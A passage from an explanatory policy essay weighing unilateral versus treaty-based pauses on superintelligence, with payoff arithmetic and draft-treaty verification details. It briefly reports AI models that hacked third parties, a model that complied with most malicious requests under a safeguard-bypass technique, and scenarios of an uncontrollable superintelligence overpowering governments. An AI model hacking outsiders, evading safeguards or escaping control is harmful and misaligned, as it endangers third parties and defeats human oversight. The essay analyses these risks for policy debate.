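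The paper has two authors affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they assume both states know how much harm losing control would do, when in practice Washington and Beijing may hold quite different beliefs about it. They think the perceived harm is rising, and cite the open letters, the opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024, but they concede that competition still dominates.

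Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, but they consider such certainty unrealistic. A country that races may convince its rival that racing is the only way to avoid domination and, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible, so declaring that a race is under way can start one. They also doubt that the winner would keep a decisive advantage for long, since the other side could steal the model or sabotage the data centre.

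In the example, they claim that abstaining raises the chance that China stops. They say that a rival is "substantially less likely" to race against a country that refrains, but do not estimate how much less. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, recommend that the United States pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts, partly because China does not yet appear determined to race. They also describe a danger that the example omits, which is that a race could cause a war. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two sides that misjudge the balance may both expect to win. Even an unjustified fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

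### Elmore's argument from duty and delay

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, has organised protests against Meta's publication of its models and ahead of the British AI summit. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she starts from moral duty rather than national interest. She argues that every actor has a duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone else stops. Ideally, she thinks, everyone would pause and then agree on standards for safe development. She would pause even before the technical details are settled, because she thinks the world is already in too much danger.

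A payoff table cannot refute Elmore's argument, because the argument concerns what a company or country may do to other people, and the table counts only what that company or country gains. Many people accept the same principle elsewhere, and would not excuse a firm for dumping poison in a river on the grounds that a competitor would have dumped it anyway. The principle is harder to apply when restraint might make things worse. Someone who believes that a Chinese lead would make catastrophe more likely can also appeal to a duty to the people the catastrophe would kill. Elmore's argument is strongest if American laboratories add most of the danger, because stopping them would then prevent harm instead of leaving someone else to cause it.

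Elmore also thinks that an American pause would slow development worldwide and leave the world safer than no pause at all. If American laboratories stopped advancing, their competitors would have no American frontier research to follow and would need longer to reach the same insights. Whether this is true depends on how much Chinese laboratories rely on American ones, but she would think Americans had a duty to stop even if Chinese laboratories would advance just as quickly alone.

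Delay helps only if the extra years produce better methods of control or a change of mind in Beijing. In the worked example, the United States still loses if it abstains and a Chinese superintelligence arrives three years later with the same 50% chance of escaping. Others who defend a unilateral pause suggest that China might proceed more carefully or stop, because a country with no competitor close behind has less reason to hurry. They propose asking how good it would be for the world if China credibly paused on its own, and then checking which of those benefits an American pause would bring. This is a useful exercise, but an American government would not value the two pauses equally, because it cares which country is left ahead.

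Elmore presents her support for unilateral pauses as a personal opinion. Her organisation campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*. PauseAI, a separate international group, has stated on its website that individual countries can and should pause right now, which Elmore interpreted as expressing the moral duty. PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of her group, according to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Her view should therefore not be taken to represent the whole pause movement, most of which asks for a global halt.

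### Where ControlAI draws the line

ControlAI supports a unilateral ban on superintelligence but opposes a unilateral ban on what goes into making it. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour set out the distinction in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* in 2026, prompted by a proposed moratorium on American data centres. They argue that it is good for a country to ban superintelligence unilaterally because an uncontrollable system able to stage a coup threatens the government of the country that builds it. They call a domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament".

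Leahy and Alfour draw the line between superintelligence and its precursors because the precursors are useful and superintelligence, in their view, is not. Armies already use AI, in Ukraine and in the American conflict with Iran. Anthropic's Mythos model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than people can, and other systems speed up biology, mathematics and most software development. A country that gave these up in the hope that its adversaries would follow would immediately lose military, economic and diplomatic strength. Leahy and Alfour call this a "leap of faith" and see no reason for China to reciprocate.

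In the worked example, racing scores 20(1 − p) points more than abstaining, where p is the risk. Leahy and Alfour regard superintelligence as uncontrollable, which puts p close to 1, so a country loses almost nothing by abstaining. Most precursors carry a much lower risk, and if p is near zero and China continues, a country that abstains loses nearly 20 points. Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 10% would not accept that abstaining from it loses almost nothing, and would probably regard the ban on superintelligence as a form of disarmament too.

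Leahy and Alfour also argue that a ban on new data centres would fail. Companies could put the money into better algorithms instead. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training GPT-2 may originally have cost about $43,000, and note that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Existing data centres could run increasingly powerful models as algorithms improved, perhaps including superintelligence, and companies could build new data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

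This argument makes Leahy and Alfour's own position harder to defend. If someone could build superintelligence with existing chips and better algorithms, a law that forbids only the finished system can be enforced only by catching a company while it is building one, which may be too late. ControlAI's British bill deals with this by monitoring chips without capping them, but it would also make it a crime to hand AI research over to AI systems. Automated research is a valuable precursor to superintelligence, so Britain would be giving something up alone. Leahy and Alfour avoid a direct contradiction because they discuss only computing power and existing AI systems, but their reason for keeping those, that they are strategic and useful for many things, also applies to automated research. By the same reasoning, they would have to oppose the American bill's pause on training large models.

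For precursors, ControlAI wants agreements that take effect only after a critical mass of countries has joined, so that no country has to go first and each can inspect the others. The unconditional ban it supports covers only AI that it thinks nobody should want, whereas someone might want the precursors.

### Abstaining while pressing China to stop

Advocates of a domestic ban also propose ways to respond if China builds the prohibited AI anyway. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home, adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere and assemble a group of countries that do the same. If anyone outside the group tried to build it, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between their intelligence services. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues that building superintelligence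 would be against any country's own interest, because the system could overpower any government's security forces.

Leahy and Alfour describe a longer series of escalating penalties for countries that break with an international agreement. Countries that build data centres above a certain size would face export controls. Those that automate too much of their economy or give general-purpose AI a part in commanding their armed forces would face sanctions, tariffs or trade embargoes. They add that countries have a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence.

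Both proposals attach these measures to an agreement, but a single country that had abstained could use most of them. It could also make a simple demand, that China stop doing what it had itself stopped doing. A country that is racing cannot ask for this without appearing to want to win. Some supporters outside ControlAI would even threaten conventional military escalation to make China slow down, while being open about having no plans to build AGI themselves. They admit that the politics are unpromising.

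The pressure would work mainly through hardware. Miotti notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and that Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Data centres that use as much power as a small city are visible to satellites, and the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available images. But the United States already applies part of this pressure by restricting chip sales to China, and that has not stopped Chinese development. Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make superintelligence projects too small to monitor within a few years.

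If economic pressure failed, the remaining options would be sabotage and force. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rival states would stop one another's superintelligence projects with covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that this might buy time, but they doubt that it could stop progress permanently, because algorithms can improve without large facilities that a rival could attack. They also warn that well-defended projects could become immune to sabotage, leaving only missiles, and that a government might strike a data centre in the mistaken belief that it held a forbidden project. They add that deterrence works only if every government already believes in it, and a leader who had not understood the threat might press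 ahead.

Pressure therefore has to raise the chance that China stops by more than it raises the chance of war. In the worked example, with a 50% risk of losing control, a 15% chance that China stops is enough to justify abstaining. If the threats used to pressure China also carried a 10% chance of a war as bad as losing control, and racing carried no risk of war, the chance that China stops would have to be about 23%. But racing does carry some risk of war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether a race or deterrence would be more likely to end in nuclear escalation.

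## The case that unilateral limits hand China the advantage

Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, rejects a domestic halt. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said at a public event on 8 September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Most politicians who agree with him worry about American power. Some people who fear losing control of AI also oppose stopping alone, because they think an early American slowdown would use up time the country will need later, when the systems are more dangerous.

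### The argument from national security

Bessent made versions of this argument throughout the year. In May, during the Beijing summit, he told CNBC that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

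Tegmark expects domestic bans to come first and cooperation to follow. If the May version of Bessent's claim is right, a country that bans superintelligence alone gives up the lead that brought China into talks. The talks so far fit the claim, since the United States was ahead when they began. But no leading country has tried banning superintelligence first, so the talks cannot show that this would fail.

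By November, Bessent was saying that the United States and China had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings while continuing to compete, The Straits Times reported. The Center for American Progress points out that the September remark assumed China would refuse to cooperate on governing AI. It is unclear whether a Chinese offer to cooperate would change Bessent's mind.

Trump applies the same reasoning to much milder measures. In late May he postponed signing an order on AI because it might get in the way of the American lead, telling reporters "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", according to an article circulated by Senator Banks's office (2026). Less than two weeks later he signed an order that asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown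 in September, Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, made this argument on CNN on 13 September: "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). He thought the industry should make its own technology safe and that government regulation could "smother American innovation". He did not rule out action altogether. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he opposed an "emergency moratorium" and added that "it's got to be done right".

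Johnson also said that if the companies at the frontier wanted to slow down, "that's fine". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped voluntarily for six months, China would catch up just as much as if Congress had ordered them to stop. The best defence of the distinction is that a company can resume as soon as it sees a rival catching up, while a law stays in force until Congress changes it or its conditions are met. That is a fair criticism of the Sanders-Casar bill, whose pause would last until a new federal regulator was operating and had set clear rules and processes for reviewing models. It would be a weaker criticism of a pause with a fixed end date.

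ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, responded to the same bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it, arguing that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did. He said a decisive Chinese lead in the most important general-purpose technology of the coming decades would then damage American competitiveness and security "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". He also argued that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families, while many of the most dire risks remained speculative. He wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside the development of more capable systems.

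Castro's claim that a ban would do nothing about the risks is the weakest part of the statement. It holds only if the first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone and Chinese developers would be no more or less careful than American ones. ITIF does not say whether it believes this. It also offers no evidence that China would continue development despite a ban, though a press release of a few paragraphs has little room for it.

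### What the lead is supposed to give

Bessent and Johnson say little about what the United States would lose by falling behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, is much more specific. It recommends tighter chip controls, action against Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones, and faster adoption of AI in democracies, but does not discuss a domestic ban. Anthropic has a commercial interest in all three recommendations, since it sells frontier models and competes with the companies that the controls would hold back. Still, its account of what a lead is worth is the fullest available to opponents of a halt.

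The cyber argument rests on an existing model. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together without human help. Anthropic argues that the party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

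Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, has argued that even a very short lead matters. With six days' head start, he said, the United States could find the holes in its systems and work to plug them, and if China were six days ahead, it would have that time instead. The article from Senator Banks's office does not explain how defenders would finish in six days. After finding a flaw, somebody still has to write a fix and install it on every affected machine.

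Anthropic says the Chinese armed forces are already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It expects a government that controls a new model to deploy the model's abilities in the field within weeks. It also expects AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would lead to an advantage in other technologies with military uses.

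The economic argument concerns how widely countries use AI as well as how good their models are. Anthropic counts domestic adoption and worldwide distribution as separate fronts in the competition. It warns that China could overcome a deficit in model quality by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap, subsidised AI abroad. A ban on superintelligence would leave American companies free to compete on both fronts with their existing models, unless it also stopped them from improving those models.

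Anthropic also expects the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI to shape the rules and norms for using it everywhere. It fears a Chinese lead most of all because dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and some of those people refuse or do the job badly. Powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic cites the facial recognition and biometric data that Chinese security agencies have used in Xinjiang, and China's sale of such technology to other autocrats. Anyone who thinks AI could make a dictatorship permanent will regard a Chinese victory as far worse than losing a trade war, though perhaps not as bad as extinction.

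Most of this evidence concerns AI that already exists or that companies expect to build soon. It is strong evidence against the American bill, which would prohibit a model able to hack into computers and so deny defenders the kind of system that helped Firefox. It is weaker evidence against a ban limited to superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI accept much of the argument about military and economic strength, and they oppose a unilateral ban on data centres because of it. They disagree with Anthropic about whether anyone would control a superintelligence once it was built. Anthropic assumes in its military and political arguments that the government with the best AI can direct it, so those arguments do not show that a superintelligence nobody could direct would benefit its owner.

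### Is there a finish line?

People who doubt that there is an AI race often point out that AI competition has no finish line. The race to the Moon ended when someone got there, but when an AI company releases a new model, rivals match it and the contest goes on. On this view, a country that pauses falls behind for a time but can catch up, so talk of "losing" makes a temporary disadvantage sound final.

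Anthropic agrees that the word "race" wrongly suggests a point after which one side has conclusively won, but it draws the opposite conclusion. It describes an ongoing contest and argues that advantages in it compound. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and as models do more of the research themselves, the best ones will help build their successors. Anthropic therefore thinks 2026 is a "breakaway opportunity" and wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

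The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI speeds up AI research enough for a small lead to grow, which evidence could settle. If it does, a six-month pause at the wrong moment could set Western countries back by far more than six months. If rivals keep catching up as they have so far, the setback would be closer to the length of the pause. People who expect the fastest acceleration also tend to worry most about losing control of AI, so the same belief strengthens the case both for and against a pause.

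Critics of deregulation also argue that if the American lead is only a few months, as most estimates have it, dropping safety rules to protect it is not worth it. The gain would last only until the next good Chinese release, while the country would go without the rules for much longer. This argument counts against Johnson's claim that regulation would smother innovation, but it is a poor defence of a halt, because a halt would soon erase such a short lead.

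*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think that the American companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would actually slow down, because each wants the others to stop while it keeps going. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said Americans assume that any country that gets ahead would push them down, because they would do the same. A state newspaper chose to print these views, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing thinks in private. But Anthropic does describe a lead as the way for democracies to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states", and a Chinese official who read that could reasonably conclude that falling behind is dangerous.

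### Spending the lead too early

Some people who work on AI safety oppose a unilateral pause, though they take loss of control as seriously as the campaigners do. They worry about losing slack, the time a leading country has before its rival catches up. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead when they build a system they don't know how to control. They could stop for up to six months to work on the problem before a Chinese laboratory reaches the same point. If the two countries are level, any pause puts China ahead immediately, and a government would have to be far more convinced of the danger before it ordered one.

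If the United States paused today without an agreement, Chinese laboratories would close part of the gap, and the United States would have less time to pause when it reached the dangerous stage. People who make this argument do want governments to restrain their AI companies. They think Washington and Beijing can each prevent a company from negligently building something that overthrows its government, and would like the two to do so together. They object to asking the leading country to pause until its rival catches up.

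They raise the same objection to the 2023 open letter, whose threshold in practice covered only OpenAI, the leading American laboratory. Full compliance would have held OpenAI in place while Chinese companies went on improving their chips and algorithms. They also warn campaigners that a domestic pause could leave the world worse off if no treaty followed, even if the pause had made a treaty slightly more likely.

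Anthropic makes part of the same case. It says that when Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies on both sides feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. The statements by Bessent, Trump and Johnson support the point about governments. In September, Dario Amodei went on to call for companies to slow down, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not, Qi reported.

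Defenders of a unilateral pause reply that China might stop too, or might slow down without American models to copy. They add that China might instead pull so far ahead that it had more slack than either country has ever had, and use it to be careful. Opponents who make the argument about slack think it is possible but unlikely that China would pause or use a lead carefully. They accept that China might lose some speed, but expect the gap between the countries to narrow anyway and much of the slowing to come early, when it is less useful.

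Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that a leading Chinese laboratory would make good use of the slack its lead gave it. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In American government tests, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures measure disclosure and misuse, and are little guide to whether a Chinese laboratory would keep control of a far more capable system. A laboratory hurrying to catch up may also behave differently once it is ahead.

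### How much slack would a pause cost?

Some simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Take a lead of six months and an early American pause of four. Three quantities matter:

- How much of the pause also delays China. If Chinese laboratories rely on American work for half their progress, a four-month American pause delays them by two months and the lead shrinks by two.
- How useful early safety work is. A month spent studying today's models might be worth a quarter or a half of a month spent on the dangerous system itself.
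- How much of the remaining lead the United States would actually spend on safety once it reached the dangerous stage.

The table shows the useful months of safety work in each case, where a month at the dangerous stage counts as one. The inputs are invented.

| Pause that carries over to China | Value of an early month | Share of the lead that the United States would spend | Useful months without an early pause | Useful months with one |
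|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | All | 6 | 3 |
| Half | 0.25 | All | 6 | 5 |
| Three quarters | 0.5 | All | 6 | 7 |
| None | 0.25 | One fifth | 1.2 | 1.4 |

If the United States would use its whole lead for safety work, an early pause helps only if the share of the slowdown that carries over to China, plus the value of an early month of safety work relative to a later one, is more than one. That condition is hard to meet, which is why people who fear superintelligence can still oppose stopping now. They expect researchers to learn most from the most advanced systems, and they expect China to keep most of its speed.

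The bottom row is a problem for their case. Slack helps only if somebody uses it. An early pause can be the better choice even if China does not slow down at all, provided that the United States would otherwise have gone through the dangerous stage without slowing down. Bessent's reason for not pausing, that China won't, will apply equally at that stage. A government that refuses to give up any of its lead today because of China has given no sign that it would do so later.

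However, companies do sometimes stop when something frightening happens. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models in July 2026 after disclosing that their models had hacked third parties, though they largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Worse incidents might persuade governments to stop them for longer, as the argument about slack requires.

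Unlike a four-month pause, a permanent ban would let China keep closing the gap. If China did not slow down at all, it would catch up in six months. If half of the US delay carried over to China, catching up would take a year, and if three quarters did, it would take two. After that the United States would have no lead left, and the case for the ban would depend on what China did with its own lead.

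### The comparison with nuclear disarmament

Those who make the argument about slack compare a unilateral halt to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once. They support treaties that reduce nuclear arsenals, but argue that if NATO disarmed alone, it would lose its deterrent and Russia and China could threaten its members with impunity, while the remaining nuclear states could still go to war with one another.

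A nuclear power can scrap some of its warheads to show good faith because it needs relatively few to deter an attack. The defenders of slack see no gesture in AI that would sacrifice so little, where giving up the lead would bring the two sides level just when they most needed room to manoeuvre. A short pause that kept most of the lead would be closer to scrapping surplus warheads, but they do not suggest one.

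The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on the danger to the owner. An American warhead threatens other countries, and the United States can leave it in its silo for decades. Campaigners for a ban believe that a superintelligence would threaten whoever built it, so they see giving it up as more like declining to build a reactor that is likely to melt down. NATO would also keep its nuclear weapons under a ban on superintelligence, which is why Tegmark expects deterrence to survive. Opponents can answer that a rival's superintelligence might find a way to defeat those weapons. Each side assumes its own answer to whether a superintelligence's owner could control it, and the analogy persuades mainly those who already think the owner would be in control.

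### A permanent ban or a temporary pause

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, did not share ITIF's enthusiasm for building faster, but he opposed the Sanders-Casar bill because its ban was both permanent and unilateral. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he found "a lot to like" in the proposal and agreed that the United States needs an AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023. He could accept Sanders's call for an immediate global pause, and thought a temporary one might be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, until people had much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

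Marcus wrote on 3 September, the day of the announcement, when the definition of superintelligence still included AI that only matched human performance. The later bill is therefore somewhat narrower than the version he wrote about, though its ban is still permanent and unilateral. He also reproduced a social media post claiming that the bill would pause "all AI development" in the United States, but the pause applies only to systems above a computing threshold.

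Marcus's alternative, a pause of several years, would outlast a six-month lead over China, and probably the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. If only the United States paused, China could overtake it just as it could under a permanent ban. A long pause avoids this objection only if China joins, which may be why he was comfortable with a global one.

Attempts to calculate the expected value of racing tend to compare it with ceding the race to China completely. If China is certain to continue, racing usually comes out ahead, as it does in the four-outcome worked example. But most people who call themselves supporters of a pause do not propose to cede the race. Some want time for governments to write rules, and others want a joint international project to build AGI more securely. Many would have the United States pause, see whether China cooperates, and resume if it refuses.

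That last option scores much better than abstaining for good. Suppose a short pause lowers the chance that the United States finishes first from 50% to 45%, and everything else in the worked example stays the same. With a 50% risk of losing control, a successful offer scores 0. If the offer fails, racing afterwards scores −56 instead of −55. The offer is therefore worth making if China has at least about a 2% chance of accepting and keeping its word, compared with the 15% needed to justify abstaining permanently. With a 10% risk of losing control, these thresholds rise to about 9% and 49%.

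The result depends on the pause being short and on Washington being willing to end it. If it dragged on until the United States had no chance of finishing first, the higher figures would apply again. It could drag on for the reasons Johnson distrusts, because a law is hard to repeal, or because a government that had called the technology too dangerous to develop would find it awkward to start again. If China accepted the offer but cheated, the United States might lose more than the five percentage points assumed here. Sanders and Casar's bill lacks this structure, because its conditions for ending the pause are all domestic.

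### Ordinary regulation is a weaker target

Johnson and Trump use the same argument against moratoriums and against ordinary safety rules. Supporters of regulation reply that safety rules cost little compared with training a frontier model, because testing a model before release, publishing the results and letting outsiders audit the work take some staff and some weeks. These rules would not wipe out a lead over China that rests largely on more and better chips.

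The Trump administration's actions since June give the reply some support. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It also exempted Chinese open-weight models from its testing framework, so American models now face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do, according to the Center for American Progress. By Bessent's logic, this should have helped China. Yet a JPMorgan analysis that Qi quoted in September still put the United States ahead in capability, with China competing hard on cost, openness and distribution. A few months is a short test, but the restrictions have not obviously ended the American lead. Illinois will go further by requiring independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

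That reply works for regulation such as audits, which a developer can pass and then train its next model. It doesn't work for a prohibition, which would deny companies everything they could have gained by building past the legal limit. The British bill contains both kinds of rule. Britain could keep a register of who uses large numbers of chips, even on its own, without losing much to China. Making it a crime to hand AI research over to AI systems would set Britain back a great deal if automated research turns out to be how everyone else makes progress.

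## The positions in between: a ban only by agreement, or a slowdown within the lead

Many people who fear superintelligence reject both a ban by one country alone and an unrestricted race. Some campaigners want a halt that begins only when China halts too. Others, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, want American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China. Both groups accept much of the objection that China would overtake a country that stopped alone. But an agreement may take years to reach, and a lead of a few months allows only a short slowdown.

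### Campaigners who want everyone to stop together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that no country would put itself at a disadvantage by agreeing. The goal, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, is "not to have your country unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". A government would therefore begin by publicly declaring its willingness to halt, and its laboratories could continue their work until the other powers had also committed.

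Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so they can hardly count forgoing it as a loss. But a country that stopped all advanced AI research alone would also give up useful systems, which is the loss ControlAI warns about. It would gain little safety in return, because Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built elsewhere would kill the country's people anyway.

The AI researcher David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests in early 2026, has proposed that company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, that the United States and China then do the same, and that an international pause follow. He noted that the United States does not pause alone at any stage. He concentrates on America because he thinks China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. Demis Hassabis and Amodei had already come close to his first step, as each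 had expressed support for slowing down if others did. Such statements bind nobody until the companies agree on what counts as a pause and how to check it.

PauseAI's *FAQ* gives a similar answer about China. The group is "primarily" asking for an international pause under a treaty that China would have to sign. It expects China to want such a treaty if other nations are certain to stop and enforcement is strong enough. It argues that a controlling government has more reason than most to fear a technology it cannot predict, and notes that only China raised the possibility of a pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI safety. But that was in 2023, and in September 2026 Beijing rejected the idea of slowing down, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion by two Carnegie Endowment researchers.

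PauseAI also says on its website that individual countries can and should pause now, the line that Holly Elmore read as a moral duty. The two statements are compatible, because "primarily" leaves room for a country to act before a treaty exists. Still, a campaigner will struggle to convince a senator that nobody is asking the United States to go first when PauseAI does so on its own website.

### How a treaty would cap training and check it

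The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the same cap and gives more detail on how verification might work.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it into a facility declared to a new International Superintelligence Agency. Inspectors should be able to reach any facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A developer planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would send the agency all its training code and an estimate of the total computation, and give inspectors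 supervised access to the data. The developer could start if the agency did not reply within 30 days, though the agency could extend that deadline. During the run, inspectors could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and the agency could order a pause if it found worrying abilities.

A cap on initial training alone would leave a gap, because companies keep improving a model afterward. The draft treaty would limit this post-training to 10^23 operations. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training, so a company could not keep upgrading a 2026 model up to the higher limit for initial training.

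The drafters admit that their numbers are guesses. The agency's director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's executive council approved it. With a two-thirds vote, the council could also allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

The voting rules may be the hardest part for the great powers to accept. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, with one vote each. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection of a suspect site, and neither Washington nor Beijing could veto it as they can a Security Council resolution. That would make cheating harder to hide, but it would also give both governments a reason not to sign.

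Countries that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the means of making them. Members would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence. The drafters' commentary compares the danger of a superintelligence built by an outsider to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Once a treaty existed, its supporters would put heavy pressure on China if it refused to join.

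Until a treaty exists, governments could take smaller steps that keep open the option of halting research later. The drafters do not recommend this, because they think the situation is already out of control, but the institute's technical governance team is working on proposals for governments that prefer it. A government might start by counting the chips on its territory, or several might found the inspection agency early. No such agency exists for AI yet, but governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and gave it a central role in checking compliance.

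### When a conditional limit takes effect

Treaties usually contain a clause that sets when they take effect, and that clause determines whether a limit really depends on China joining. Some treaties take effect once a set number of countries have ratified them. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification, and it bound the countries that had joined whether or not their rivals had. A superintelligence treaty with a similar clause could bind the United States and its allies while China stayed out, so they would in effect be limiting themselves unilaterally.

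Other clauses name the countries that must join. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Several, including the United States and China, have not, so it is still not in force.

One country could write such a condition into its own law. Congress could ban training runs above some threshold, effective the day the president certifies that China has passed an equivalent ban and admitted inspectors. None of the three bills described earlier has such a clause for its domestic limits.

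Under a conditional law, the country loses nothing if China refuses, but its own laboratories face no limits in the meantime. Suppose laboratories will build an uncontrollable system in 24 months. If talks take 18 months and governments then need the draft's 120 days to gather their chips, the limits arrive with about two months to spare. If the talks take 24 months, the limits arrive too late. If China never agrees, American laboratories never have to stop, so the condition gives Beijing a veto over American safety law.

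In the Astral Codex Ten dialogue, the supporter of a pause proposes that the American and Chinese governments design it now. They would agree on a red line that would trigger the pause and on "green lines", the methods of control they would need to see before ending it. The pause would apply only to training new models, so people could go on using existing ones. If an alarming incident then changed minds in Washington and Beijing, having a plan ready would save months of drafting, though each government would still have to believe that the other had stopped.

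Supporters of an agreement also disagree about whether being behind in the AI race makes China more or less likely to accept one. The supporter in the dialogue argues that because China is losing, it has a stronger incentive to pause than the United States does. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

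Both arguments start from the fact that China is behind. China would want the United States to stop if it expected to lose, but it would not want to freeze the gap if it expected to catch up. Negotiators could let China reach the American level before the limit applied to it, but then the United States would give up its lead by treaty instead of by domestic law.

### Does anyone want a unilateral pause?

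In the March 2026 dialogue by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause insists that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral one and quotes Yudkowsky, Krueger and PauseAI as evidence. The supporter challenges the opponent to name anyone who does, and promises to criticise them just as hard.

By December 2026, Elmore had defended unilateral pauses, and Sanders and Casar had supported pausing advanced AI in the United States whatever China did. The data-centre moratorium and the British bill are also unilateral.

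In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, Alexander helped to write, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On 1 December its researcher Eli Lifland proposed a temporary unilateral pause in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. One deal Lifland would accept is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

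Alexander was right about the campaigners he quoted, and opponents who accuse Krueger of wanting America to stop alone still misstate his position. But the challenge no longer works as a reply to every critic, because ITIF described the Sanders-Casar bill correctly when it objected that China would keep building under it.

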